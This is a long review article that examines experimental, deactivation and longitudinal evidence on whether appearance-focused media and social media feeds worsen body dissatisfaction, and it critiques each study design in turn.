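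*Impact on women's body satisfaction of exposure to postpartum imagery* found no effect among 308 Australian women who had given birth in the previous two years. The women looked at 15 Instagram pictures of women with thin to average bodies, for seven seconds each. One group saw only these pictures, while the others also saw 5 or 15 pictures with health information. Average ratings of their bodies changed by at most 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the groups didn't differ.

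This is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it appears. All three groups saw the same 15 bodies, so comparing them tests only whether health information helps. The before-and-after ratings could reflect the effect of seeing the bodies, but there was no neutral group to show how ratings would have changed without them. The researchers also switched the online survey from one version to the next by hand instead of assigning women at random. About 60% of the first group came from general social media posts, compared with 35% of the second.

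### What the pooled results show

Meta-analyses have combined experiments like these for more than two decades. *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* (2002) covered 25 studies and found that women felt worse about their bodies after seeing thin models than after seeing larger models or objects. *The role of the media in body image concerns among women* (2008) covered 77 experimental and correlational studies and found an effect of 0.28 on dissatisfaction.

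Later reviews reported much smaller averages. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?* (Jackson, Ye and colleagues, 2021) summarises two of them. Ferguson combined more than 200 experimental and correlational studies and found a correlation of 0.07 between media exposure and women's body dissatisfaction, which he considered negligible. Among women who were already dissatisfied, the correlation was 0.26. *Media Effects of Experimental Presentation of the Ideal Physique* (Hausenblas, Campbell and colleagues, 2014) was limited to laboratory experiments that measured both groups before and after exposure. Across the 33 included, the average effect on dissatisfaction was 0.03, but 0.34 among people at risk of an eating disorder.

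The table gives Ferguson's correlations converted to d, assuming groups of equal size, and uses positive values for harmful effects throughout. It includes the pooled estimate for upward comparison on social media.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average effect | Effect in vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The role of the media in body image concerns among women* | 77 studies of mixed design | 0.28 | – |
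| Ferguson | More than 200 studies of mixed design | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Hausenblas and colleagues | 33 before-and-after experiments | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Upward comparison on social media | Experiments from 48 articles | 0.31 | – |

The disagreement is partly about which studies to count. Hausenblas and colleagues had the strictest inclusion criteria and found the smallest average effect, as one would expect if weaker designs exaggerate it. However, the experiments they included mostly concerned older media, and viewers may compare themselves more with pictures of ordinary people on social media than with pictures of models.

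The choice of comparison also matters. Bould, Carnegie and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes*, point out that 75 of the studies in the 2008 meta-analysis either had no control group or compared thin models with neutral images. Women in such studies may have been reacting to attractive, glamorous people in general rather than to thinness. This is a serious objection to a theory about thin ideals, but it matters less for judging a feed, where the alternative to a fitness video may well be a cooking clip.

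Two newer meta-analyses don't settle the dispute, because neither provides a new estimate of the immediate effect of idealized images. Vlasak, Barth and Augner (2025), in *Don’t feel comfortable in your own skin?*, combined studies published up to October 2023 on how body dissatisfaction relates to social media use, which is of little use for estimating the effect of particular content. *Impact of body-positive social media content on body image perception* reviewed 56 studies published up to 2024 on content meant to improve body image.

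### Whether vulnerable people react more

An average near zero could mean that hardly anyone reacts, or that opposite reactions cancel out. Jackson and colleagues cite Frederick and colleagues' argument that some women feel better after seeing thin bodies, because the pictures remind them that their own body is close to the ideal. The figures from Hausenblas and colleagues make much of this unlikely, since people not selected for risk showed an average effect of only −0.03. Combining that figure with the 0.34 for people at risk would give an average of 0.03 if people at risk supplied about a sixth of the evidence.

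Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on 205 Chinese students, using a social media trend in which women held a sheet of A4 paper upright to show that it could hide their waist. One group saw ten thin women passing this test. Another saw the same women holding the paper and a pen in front of their chests, as if they had passed an exam, and a third saw women of average size doing the same. Dissatisfaction didn't rise more in the first group than in the others. In the first group, women who were usually more dissatisfied became slightly more so, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in their final scores.

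The same relationship was not statistically significant in the other two groups, and Jackson and colleagues take this as a sign that the trend itself affects dissatisfied women. But they analysed each group separately. The standardized coefficients were 0.18, 0.09 and 0.07, and differences that small could easily arise by chance in groups of about 70.

Bould and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They took photographs of ten women of normal weight from a University of Bristol collection and digitally widened or narrowed them, so that only body size varied. Participants saw one version for 15 minutes while doing a memory task that made them look closely. The first experiment recruited 90 young women, and the second 96 with high body dissatisfaction. On a ten-point scale, body satisfaction rose more among women who saw the widened bodies than among those who saw the narrowed ones, by 0.31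 points in the first experiment and 0.96 in the second.

The dissatisfied women's satisfaction rose by 0.09 after they saw the narrowed bodies, by 0.47 after the unaltered pictures and by 1.05 after the widened ones. Bould and colleagues suggest that the narrowed pictures looked much like the media images the women already saw every day. If so, brief experiments could miss harm done by years of seeing thin bodies, because another 15 minutes of them might change nothing.

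It is more likely than not that viewers who are dissatisfied with their bodies react more strongly, since two meta-analyses with different inclusion criteria agree. If so, the average effect would be a poor guide to the effect of a feed that sends more diet videos to dissatisfied people, because the people who see the most of them would also react most.

### Objections to the design

Participants who guess a study's purpose may answer as they think the researchers expect, which psychologists call a demand effect. Comparison with the neutral group doesn't remove this effect, because videos of people starving themselves hint at the expected answer and videos of recipes and animals don't. Bould and colleagues asked participants to come in close-fitting clothes and to look in a full-length mirror before the final ratings. They didn't check whether anyone had guessed the study's purpose.

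Jackson and colleagues tried to hide their study's purpose. They presented the session as three unrelated studies, mixed the body questions with others about personality and academic ability, and put a five-minute reaction test between the first ratings and the pictures. Only four women guessed that the study was about how images affect feelings about appearance, and none of them connected the pictures with their first answers. The experiment found no average effect, which is consistent with demand effects inflating the results of the others, but its pictures were also much milder than pro-anorexia videos. Hints about a study's purpose also don't always produce an effect. Women in the postpartum study were told that they would answer questions about body image before and after seeing Instagram pictures, yet their ratings barely changed.

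Another objection is that researchers choose the content. For an experiment on "What I eat in a day" videos, Fiuza and Rodgers selected ones that showed about 1,500 calories or less, which is the restrictive end of the genre. Blackburn and Hogg mixed fitspiration with pro-anorexia videos because TikTok mixes them too, and they admit that they can't separate the effects of the two. The usual defence is that controlling the content lets researchers identify the cause. Bould and colleagues, for example, could attribute their result to body size only because they had altered the pictures.

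None of these experiments showed participants a feed that had adapted to them. Personalization could strengthen reactions by finding the videos that hold a person's attention, or weaken them because people at home can swipe away what they dislike. Midgley and colleagues avoided this problem by having people rate themselves while browsing their own feeds, but could not control what those people saw.

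Many experiments also exclude the people of greatest concern. Bould and colleagues turned away anyone with a diagnosed eating disorder, and Blackburn and Hogg removed a participant who disclosed one. Showing such people harmful content raises ethical problems, and *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a narrative review, describes research with clinical samples as limited. Blackburn and Hogg do cite a master's thesis by Green in which people with diagnosed eating disorders reported worse symptoms after ten minutes of pro-anorexia content on Tumblr. In *Addressing the Negative Impact of Social Media on Body Image*, women with elevated symptoms reacted less strongly to fitspiration images after a brief online treatment than before it. Researchers can therefore study this group if they also offer help.

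Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Small samples make it worse. According to *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media*, the 38 experiments in one 2021 meta-analysis had between 47 and 501 participants. An experiment that splits 47 people into two groups has 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 or larger. If scores before and after correlate at 0.9, as they did for Jackson and colleagues, that threshold falls to about 0.36, which is still above every average in the table. An experiment that small will usually miss a real effect of ordinary size, and will tend to overestimate any it does find.

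Publication bias could therefore explain some of the larger averages, but it is unlikely to explain the average of 0.03 that Hausenblas and colleagues found. It could also affect the results for vulnerable people, because researchers who find no overall effect have a reason to look for one in subgroups. Registering hypotheses in advance limits this. Blackburn and Hogg did not register theirs, but Bould and colleagues did for their second experiment, which showed a clearer effect on satisfaction than their first.

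### A day later

Nearly all these experiments take their last measurement within minutes of the viewing session, but Bould and colleagues measured 84 of the women in their second experiment again after 24 hours. The 0.96-point gap between those who had seen widened bodies and those who had seen narrowed ones had shrunk to about 0.6. Taken at face value, this means almost two-thirds of the effect lasted a day. That is closer to the faster-fading of the two invented cases in the accumulation model (r = 0.5) than to the slower one (r = 0.95).

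The estimate is fragile, though. The evidence that satisfaction still differed weakened once the researchers adjusted for age, weight and mood (p rose from 0.03 to 0.08), and the change in how large the women judged their own bodies to be had disappeared. Strickland and colleagues followed people for nine weeks after an experiment, but *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* reports on the opposite direction of influence. People with more disordered eating at the start engaged more with restrictive eating content later.

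To measure what a second session adds, researchers have to show people the content again. Viewers might habituate or become sensitized, so even a precise measurement of how the effect of one session fades would not show the effect of the next.

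## Experiments that change exposure for days, weeks or months

The most direct way to test whether effects accumulate is to randomize people's exposure over time. Researchers give some people appearance-focused content every day, give others something else, and measure both groups repeatedly.

The timing of the gap between groups matters as much as its size. In the accumulation model with a constant daily dose, the gap after 28 days is only twice the gap after one day if half of each effect persists to the next day (r = 0.5), but about 15 times as large if 95% persists. If viewers habituate, the gap shrinks while they are still watching. After the content stops, a gap caused by a fast-fading effect disappears within days, whereas one caused by a changed personal standard should last for weeks. Researchers need ratings from many days, including some after exposure ends, to detect these patterns,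 but most trials have only one rating before exposure and one after.

### A month of fitspiration

The fullest day-by-day record comes from Fioravanti, Svicher and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the impact of daily exposure to body-positive and fitspiration Instagram content*. They randomly assigned 122 young Italian women to follow one of three Instagram profiles for 28 days. One profile showed body-positive pictures, one showed fitspiration, and one showed neutral pictures such as animals and landscapes. Each showed four pictures a day. The women also followed popular hashtags of the same kind. Every evening they answered a question about that day's pictures, then rated their mood, their satisfaction with their body and how much the pictures had made them compare their looks.

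The table gives the average change over the 28 days on scales from 0 to 10. Some cells hold two figures because the researchers compared the groups two at a time and got slightly different estimates.

| Measure | Body-positive | Fitspiration | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body satisfaction | +2.26 or +2.44 | +1.41 | +1.72 |
| Appearance comparison | +0.63 | +2.05 | +1.48 |
| Positive mood | +1.86 or +2.04 | +1.06 | +1.21 |
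| Negative mood | +1.24 | +2.23 | +1.40 |

Satisfaction rose in all three groups, including the one that saw fitspiration, but it rose more in the neutral group, which saw landscapes, animals and plants. Fioravanti and colleagues suggest that fit bodies may inspire women to improve themselves and so feel better, but that would not explain the larger rise in the neutral group. Oddly, every group also reported more positive mood and more negative mood, and women in the neutral group said that the pictures made them compare their looks more as the month went on. Fioravanti and colleagues think other content on Instagram may have affected the neutral group's mood. It seems more likely that people use a slider differently after a month of the same questions. If so, only the differences between groups mean much.

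Satisfaction grew by about one point more with body-positive pictures than with fitspiration (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.36). Body-positive pictures may have helped, fitspiration may have hurt, or both. Harm from fitspiration would show up as a difference from neutral pictures, which the researchers tested for mood and appearance comparison but not for satisfaction. Their estimates imply that satisfaction grew 0.3 to 0.5 points less with fitspiration than with neutral pictures, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Experiments on upward comparison find an effect of about that size after a single session, so if the difference is real, the daily effects don't seem to have added up over the 28 days.

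The analysis also fitted a straight line to each woman's ratings. A straight line has a constant slope, so it can't show whether the groups kept diverging or separated in the first week and then stayed the same distance apart.

Fioravanti and colleagues summarise two experiments in which people saw fitspiration for seven days. Yee and colleagues found that fitspiration worsened men's body image, especially if they were already unhappy with their muscularity. In Krug and colleagues' experiment, women felt more pressure to reach an ideal body and were less satisfied with their fitness. But they were no less satisfied with their weight or muscle tone, and they didn't compare themselves with others more often.

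In a five-day experiment, body satisfaction rose steadily while 51 women viewed thin-ideal messages on 80 magazine pages. It rose faster in women who compared themselves with the models to improve themselves, and more slowly in those who did so to judge how they measured up. Because all the women saw these messages, the rise could again come from answering the same questions repeatedly. More troublingly, women who tended to compare their bodies with others' also took up more weight-loss behavior. Satisfaction can rise because someone has started a diet, so researchers who measured only satisfaction might record harmful dieting, such as a fifteen-year-old skipping breakfast, as an improvement.

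### Two weeks of posts meant to help

Fardouly, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Can Following Body Positive or Appearance Neutral Facebook Pages ...*, tried to improve body image. They randomly assigned 221 Australian women aged 18 to 25 to join a Facebook group with body-positive posts, join one with posts about science, art and travel, or use Facebook as usual. New posts went up in both groups three times a day for 14 days and appeared among the other content in the women's feeds.

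Body dissatisfaction fell in both groups that received posts and stayed the same in the third. These levels had not changed significantly four weeks later. The body-positive posts also made women less inclined to compare their looks with other people's, but had no effect on mood or on body appreciation, a measure of respect for one's own body.

These results cover only 159 women. Fardouly and colleagues had excluded some participants, including 29 women who joined a group but reported seeing none of its posts or couldn't recall what the posts were about. When they included everyone who had completed the second survey, none of the effects was statistically significant. UNSW Sydney, Fardouly's university, announced the benefits without mentioning this result.

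The larger analysis deserves more trust. Women who notice and remember posts about accepting their bodies may differ from women who scroll past them, and may have been about to feel better anyway. The researchers could identify the inattentive women in the groups that received posts, but not the women in the third group who would have ignored them. Excluding women from only some of the groups makes the randomized groups less comparable. But including women who didn't see the posts dilutes any real effect, so the trial leaves open whether the posts help people who look at them.

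Even the women who stayed in the study recalled seeing, on average, only 16 of the 42 posts in the body-positive group and 13 of the 42 in the neutral group. If about one post a day can change body image for a month, ordinary feeds should have large effects, but observational studies don't find them. Fardouly and colleagues offer a more modest explanation, that any post without an idealized body dilutes the rest of the feed and gives women fewer chances to compare their bodies with others', but they didn't record what else the women saw.

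### Two thousand photographs in a week

*Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception ...* (Bould, Noonan and colleagues, 2020) extended the team's earlier single-session tests of digitally widened and narrowed bodies to a week of repeated exposure. The researchers gave laptops to 93 women aged 18 to 30, most of them students in Oxford. Twice a day, the women spent five minutes looking at photographs of women's bodies and pressing a key to show whether each was the same woman as the one before. One group saw bodies altered to look underweight, another saw the same women altered to look overweight, and a third saw versions in between.

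The laptops logged an average of 1,934 picture displays per person, out of a maximum of 2,016. That is more than the fifteen-year-old's 1,800 videos over three months, although each participant saw only eight different photographs, for two seconds at a time.

The pictures changed how the women saw other people's bodies. Before and after the week, they sorted 90 photographs of bodies into underweight, overweight and neither. Compared with the group that saw in-between bodies, women who saw thin bodies put about six fewer photographs in the underweight category and six more in the overweight one. Women who saw larger bodies shifted the opposite way. This is probably a visual aftereffect, as when a still object seems to move after someone has watched movement in one direction. A third of the women had done their last session more than six hours before the final test, so the shift appears to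 last for hours.

The trial found no clear matching change in women's satisfaction with their own size. On a scale from 0 to 10, women who had seen thin bodies ended up 0.16 points more satisfied than the in-between group (95% confidence interval −0.56 to 0.88). A drop of more than about 0.3 standard deviations is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. Women who had seen larger bodies were, if anything, less satisfied, the reverse of what the team had found after a single session.

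The women also adjusted a computer-generated figure to the size they would most like to be. Those who had seen thin bodies made a thinner figure, which could be an early sign that they were internalizing a thinner standard. But they also made a thinner figure when they were trying to show their actual size. The researchers think the figure looked larger to women who had got used to thin bodies, so these women slimmed it down to compensate. The evidence for a thinner ideal also weakened when the analysis controlled for factors such as the women's weight and media use (p rose from 0.03 to 0.10).

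### Fifteen months of a magazine

The longest trial predates social media. Stice, Spangler and Agras (2001) randomly assigned 219 adolescent girls to receive either a 15-month subscription to a fashion magazine or no subscription. On average, the subscription had no effect on the girls' internalization of the thin ideal, body dissatisfaction or dieting. It did have adverse effects on girls who, at the start, felt pressure to be thin, were dissatisfied with their bodies or had little social support.

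The result for vulnerable girls resembles the pattern in single-session experiments, where people at risk reacted more strongly than others. It is less certain than the average effect, because the researchers examined several outcomes and several kinds of vulnerability, and the more combinations a study examines, the likelier some are to differ by chance. This is the only one of these trials that lasted long enough for a personal standard to change slowly.

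The exposure was also small by current standards, at one magazine issue a month for fifteen months. Girls without the subscription could still read magazines, and the researchers had to rely on the girls' own reports of how much they read. A feed can show more bodies in an evening than a magazine prints in an issue, and it adapts to the viewer. The lack of an average effect is therefore only weak evidence that heavy use of a feed is harmless. Any harm to vulnerable girls from so little exposure would be a reason for concern.

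### Cutting social media use in half

Other experiments have reduced exposure. *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress* (Thai, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports data from 220 Canadian students aged 17 to 25 who used social media on their phones for at least two hours a day and had symptoms of depression or anxiety. After a week of normal use, the researchers asked a randomly chosen group to stay under an hour a day for three weeks. All participants sent in a daily screenshot of their phone's screen-time report.

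| | Limited use: before | Limited use: after | Usual use: before | Usual use: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 168 | 78 | 181 | 189 |
| Appearance esteem (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.15 | 2.72 | 2.76 |
| Weight esteem (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.32 | 3.01 | 3.02 |

Appearance esteem improved by 0.16 points more in the group that cut down than in the other group (p = 0.022), and weight esteem by 0.15 points more (p = 0.026). Those differences are about 0.18 and 0.14 standard deviations of the starting scores. Thai and colleagues report larger effect sizes, 0.33 and 0.27, but these measure only the change within the group that cut down, without subtracting the change in the other group. In a smaller pilot trial, the same approach had improved appearance esteem but not weight esteem.

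The groups differed by 0.23 points on appearance esteem at the start, which is more than the effect itself. This difference probably didn't create the result, because scores that start high by chance tend to drift back down, and here the higher group rose further. A more serious problem is that the phones tracked only some apps, which left out YouTube and anything people did on a laptop. Thai and colleagues argue that participants are unlikely to have moved their scrolling to other devices, since their body image would not have improved if they had, but here they assume the conclusion the trial was supposed to test.

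The result is compatible with very different rates of fading. Suppose that the whole 0.18 came from seeing less social media, and that the harm is proportional to the minutes spent on it. The students cut their use by 53%. With r = 0.5, the cut would have produced its full benefit within days, and the original 168 minutes a day must have been lowering their appearance esteem by about 0.34 standard deviations. With r = 0.95, the cut would have produced only two-thirds of its full benefit in three weeks, and the original use must have been lowering their appearance esteem by about 0.5 standard deviations. One measurement at the end can't distinguish these cases, but ratings every few days could have.

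Much larger trials have found smaller benefits for mood. Allcott and colleagues (2025) had participants give up Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while a comparison group gave up the same app for only the first week. Leaving Facebook for the full period improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. A trial the size of Thai and colleagues' would almost certainly miss effects that small. The index didn't include body image, so body image may have improved more than mood did, or not at all.

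### Project Mercury

Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury. The study became public through *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other social media companies. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Fast Company. Meta didn't publish the findings and ended the project.

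Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". He argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, and that this shows nothing about how Facebook affects its users (Firstpost, *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down*, 2025). According to the plaintiffs, some Meta employees had rejected a similar explanation inside the company.

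Stone's objection is reasonable, and it applies to published trials too, because people know whether they have given up an app. Thai and colleagues didn't disclose their purpose, but they recruited students for a study called "Limiting Social Media Screen-time on iPhones and Androids" and emailed one group every day with a reminder to cut down. The students could easily have guessed which group the researchers expected to benefit. But the objection establishes only that expectations could explain the result. Meta could have tested this by asking people beforehand what they thought would happen and then checking whether the skeptics improved as well. It could also have had the comparison group give up something else with a bad reputation, such as mobile games.

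Project Mercury adds little to the evidence on body image. The drop in social comparison is relevant, but people also compare money, popularity and holidays. The press accounts don't give the size of the effects, and lawyers for one side chose which documents to quote.

### What goes away with the app

Even without expectation effects, a trial that removes an app can't isolate the effect of appearance-focused content. Someone who deletes Instagram stops seeing advertisements, news, arguments and friends' parties as well as fitness videos. They may sleep more or go outside. They may also lose touch with people who made them feel better about themselves, which would hide some of the benefit. Thai and colleagues didn't limit messaging or video calls, so participants could keep talking to friends, but cutting use by 90 minutes a day still frees that time for other activities. In the same trial,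 limiting social media also reduced depression and anxiety, and people who are less depressed may judge their looks less harshly.

Trials that add content avoid most of this. When one group sees fitspiration and another sees landscapes, people in both groups still have contact with friends, see advertisements and sometimes sleep badly, so a difference between the groups should come from the pictures. These trials are less realistic than removal trials, which act on people's real feeds. As in single-session experiments, researchers choose the pictures, and here the pictures make up only a small part of what each person sees. Four pictures a day may be too few to matter in an hour or more of scrolling.

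A trial could combine these advantages by filtering appearance-focused posts out of people's own feeds and leaving everything else in place. None of these trials did this, though Fardouly and colleagues' neutral group, which diluted the feed slightly, came closest.

Removing content may not reverse the effects of adding it. If years of exposure have led someone to adopt a thin ideal as a personal standard, three weeks away from Instagram might not change that. A removal trial that found no improvement could therefore mean either that the app had done no harm or that the harm was lasting.

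Blinding is possible when researchers add content, but they seldom manage it. Fardouly and colleagues criticise the Italian trial because it made little attempt to disguise its purpose and asked women to recall the day's pictures just before they rated their bodies. Fardouly's team told participants in their own study that the research was about memory, and buried the body-image questions among others about sleep and personality. In the Oxford trial, neither the women nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. That trial had the best blinding and the most complete record of exposure, and it found no effect on satisfaction. This does not show that expectations produced the effects in the other trials, because the Oxford trial's memory task with eight photographs differs from Instagram in most other ways.

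The choice of participants also limits these findings. Participants were at least 17 in every trial except the magazine trial, and *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* found stronger effects in people under 19. The Oxford trial also excluded anyone who had ever had an eating disorder, and its participants began fairly content, with an average satisfaction of 6.1 out of 10.

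### Whether the effects add up

None of these trials demonstrates the widening gap between groups that we would expect if effects accumulated steadily. The Italian groups did move apart, but the analysis assumed that change followed a straight line, so it can't show how the gap developed over time. The harm to vulnerable girls in the magazine trial could fit accumulation, but it could also fit a threshold that only those girls crossed, or a reaction to each issue that faded before the next one arrived.

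The Oxford result fits fading or habituation better. If each session had lowered satisfaction and most of the effect had lasted, fourteen sessions should have produced a larger gap than one, but the trial detected no gap. The same meta-analysis also gives habituation some support, since it found that women who saw more images in single-session experiments reacted less. Alternatively, the women in the one-week trial may not have been susceptible. The team had found its clearest single-session effect in women it selected for high body dissatisfaction, and it didn't select the women in this trial that way.

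Fardouly and colleagues' follow-up is the only direct sign that an effect of social media posts can last after people stop seeing them. If 95% of the effect carried over from each day to the next (r = 0.95), about a quarter of the improvement should have remained after four weeks, and with r = 0.5, none. They found no significant decline, but a quarter of the women had dropped out by then, and with 120 left, the study could have missed a substantial decline.

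The reduction and deactivation trials can't distinguish accumulation from fading, because they measured people too rarely or reported outcomes other than body image. The easiest improvement would be to keep measuring body image after the exposure ends. Fioravanti and colleagues had 122 women rate their bodies every evening, but stopped collecting ratings on the day they stopped showing the pictures.

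## Studies that follow the same people for months or years

Only one of the trials that changed what people saw lasted longer than six weeks, and it tested a magazine. To study longer periods, researchers have to observe people without controlling their exposure. A cohort study follows a group over time, while members of a panel study answer the same questions in several rounds, called waves. Both rely on the order of events. Suppose some teenagers see more appearance-focused content in spring than others who are equally dissatisfied with their bodies at the time. If those who saw more are the more dissatisfied group by autumn, the content may be the reason.

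### Predicting one survey from an earlier one

In *The longitudinal associations between appearance-focused social network site use and body dissatisfaction*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,999 Chinese college students three times over a year. Students who said in the first survey that they often browsed content about good looks, slim or muscular bodies and stylish clothes were slightly more dissatisfied with their bodies in the third (r = 0.12). The link remained after the researchers adjusted for gender, body mass index and general social media use.

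The researchers acknowledge, however, that they didn't adjust for how dissatisfied the students were at the start. Suppose browsing and dissatisfaction already correlated at 0.2 in the first survey, because dissatisfied students seek out such content, and that early and later dissatisfaction correlated at 0.6. Early browsing would then correlate with later dissatisfaction at 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 even if the content had no effect.

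The cross-lagged panel model includes the earlier score. For two waves it consists of two equations:

D₂ = a D₁ + b A₁ + error

A₂ = c A₁ + d D₁ + error

D is body dissatisfaction, A is the person's social media activity, and the numbers mark the waves. The coefficients a and c measure how far people keep their position relative to others. Among people who were equally dissatisfied in the first wave, the cross-lagged coefficient b measures how much more dissatisfied the more active ones were in the second. The coefficient d measures the opposite direction, from dissatisfaction to later activity. Researchers usually report these coefficients in standard deviations, as β.

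De Vries, Peter and colleagues (2015), in *Adolescents’ Social Network Site Use, Peer Appearance-Related Feedback, and Body Dissatisfaction*, fitted this model to answers from 604 Dutch adolescents in 2008 and again about 18 months later. They measured exposure with a single question about how often the adolescents visited Hyves, then the most popular social network in the Netherlands. More frequent visits predicted more dissatisfaction (β = 0.10, p = 0.008), while dissatisfaction didn't significantly predict later visits (β = 0.04). A teenager who "always" visited Hyves ended up about 0.16 points more dissatisfied on a scale from 0 to 4, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, than one who started out equally dissatisfied but never visited.

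Jarman and colleagues surveyed 1,911 Australian adolescents three times over a year. They found hardly any direct link between social media use and later body satisfaction, but they did find an indirect one. Heavier users went on to compare themselves with others more, and those who compared themselves more went on to be less satisfied with their bodies. The reverse also held. Less satisfied adolescents went on to compare themselves more, and those who compared themselves more went on to use social media more.

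Influence in both directions also appears in adults. *A prospective examination of relationships between social media use and body dissatisfaction* (Marques, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) used five yearly surveys of 6,258 New Zealanders with an average age of 53. In women, social media use predicted slightly more dissatisfaction a year later, and dissatisfaction predicted slightly more use. In men, only the link from dissatisfaction to later use was significant. A study that tested only whether use predicts later dissatisfaction would not detect that link.

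Zheng and Zhao (2024), in *Longitudinal Relationships Between Ideal Body Short-Form Video Exposure, Self-Objectification, and Preference*, surveyed 215 Chinese women twice, six months apart. Women who said they often watched short videos of thin women went on to monitor their own looks slightly less than others did (β = −0.11). Zheng and Zhao had expected the opposite, and suggest that the videos may have led some viewers to exercise and so to think more about what their bodies can do. They also urge caution, since no other longitudinal study had tested such videos. The sample was small and mostly well educated, and monitoring one's looks isn't the same as disliking them.

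The same survey gives a clearer example of people's tastes shaping what they watch. Women who preferred muscular partners watched more videos of muscular men six months later, but watching those videos didn't predict a stronger preference.

### Separating a person's usual level from changes

In 2015, Hamaker and colleagues criticized the cross-lagged panel model for mixing lasting differences between people with changes within each person. Some teenagers are usually more dissatisfied with their bodies than others, and every teenager also has better and worse months. A single survey captures both, so adjusting for the first survey removes only part of the lasting difference between people.

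This invented example shows how people can differ consistently even though changes in their activity have no effect. Three teenagers answer three surveys on scales from 0 to 10.

| | Usual activity | Activity in each wave | Usual dissatisfaction | Dissatisfaction in each wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 6, 4, 5 | 5 | 5, 6, 4 |
| Cara | 8 | 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 9, 7, 8 |

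Cara is the most active and the most dissatisfied, and Anna is the least active and the least dissatisfied, so early activity predicts later dissatisfaction almost perfectly across the three teenagers. But each teenager was more active than usual at one survey before the last, and at the next survey Ben was more dissatisfied than usual, Anna was less dissatisfied than usual, and Cara was exactly at her usual level. On average, then, dissatisfaction was no different from usual after a period of higher activity. Perhaps Cara's family talks constantly about weight, which both makes her unhappy and draws her to fitness content.

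The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model splits each score accordingly:

activity in wave t = group average in wave t + the person's usual difference from it + a(t)

dissatisfaction in wave t = group average in wave t + the person's usual difference from it + d(t)

The usual differences are the random intercepts. What remains, a(t) and d(t), are the person's deviations from their own level, and only these enter the equation that links one wave to the next:

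d(t+1) = φ d(t) + β a(t) + error

Here φ is the share of a deviation in dissatisfaction that carries over to the next wave. The within-person effect, β, measures whether a person's dissatisfaction is higher than usual after a wave in which their activity was higher than usual. The correlation between the random intercepts measures the between-person link. The model requires at least three waves, so researchers couldn't apply it to the two-wave Dutch or Chinese data.

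The older model's error depends on how strongly people's usual levels on the two measures are correlated. Suppose that usual levels account for half the variation in each score and correlate at 0.5, and that the rest of the variation is temporary and has no later effect. The older model would then give a β of about 0.13 even though the true within-person effect is zero.

That is larger than the Dutch result, but the Dutch figures suggest a weaker link between people's usual levels of use and dissatisfaction. The four correlations between visits to Hyves and dissatisfaction, within and across the two waves, ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. If all four reflected one stable link of about 0.08, the older model would give a β of about 0.03. So lasting differences between people probably explain only part of the 0.10 that de Vries and colleagues found, though chance could explain the rest.

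Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, showed that separating differences between people from changes within each person can alter the results. They used eight waves of a British household survey covering 12,672 children aged 10 to 15, and ran 2,268 versions of the analysis to test how much the results depended on their analytical choices. The median correlation between people was −0.13, meaning that heavier users were somewhat less satisfied with life. The median within-person effect of social media use was −0.05. Among girls, using social media more than usual predicted slightly lower satisfaction with every area of life examined except appearance. The children reported how many hours they spent chatting on sites such as Bebo and Myspace, so this exception is weak evidence about video feeds.

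### The Czech survey

Kvardova and colleagues applied the random-intercept model to appearance-focused content. They first surveyed 2,500 adolescents in June 2021, then ran further waves in December 2021 and June 2022. Of the six questions on appearance activity, three were about whether the people a teenager followed posted, shared, liked or commented on content about the bodies they wanted, eating for a nice body, or becoming lean or muscular, and three were about whether the teenager did so too.

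The survey also shows why each person's usual level matters. Dissatisfaction correlated at 0.61 between the first and second waves and at 0.65 between the second and third. If each score depended only on the one before it, the first and third waves should correlate at about 0.61 × 0.65 = 0.40. They correlated at 0.60, as one would expect if most teenagers kept returning to their own usual level.

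When a teenager's activity was higher than usual, their dissatisfaction was not higher than usual six months later. The coefficients were 0.01 for the first interval and 0.04 for the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. Dissatisfaction didn't predict later activity either, and the results for girls and boys were similar.

These estimates are less precise than one might expect from a sample of 2,500. The second coefficient's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.18. That range includes the 0.10 that de Vries and colleagues found, so the Czech result doesn't contradict theirs as directly as it seems to.

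The between-person results are easy to misread. The paper's abstract mentions significant correlations between people, which might suggest that active teenagers were more dissatisfied, like Cara. They weren't. Usual activity and usual dissatisfaction correlated at −0.02. The significant correlations ran through other measures:

| Correlation between usual levels | Activity | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
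| Internalization | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Appearance comparison | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Activity | – | −0.02 |

Activity and body dissatisfaction can each correlate with comparison without correlating with each other. For example, some teenagers may compare themselves a lot because they enjoy fitness content, and others because they dislike their bodies.

Teenagers' usual levels of activity and dissatisfaction were almost uncorrelated (−0.02), which is some evidence against cumulative harm. If years of exposure before June 2021 had left the most active teenagers permanently more dissatisfied, the random intercepts would have absorbed that harm and the within-person coefficients would have missed it. The usual levels should then have been correlated. However, a harmful effect on some teenagers could have offset a tendency for more confident ones to post about their bodies.

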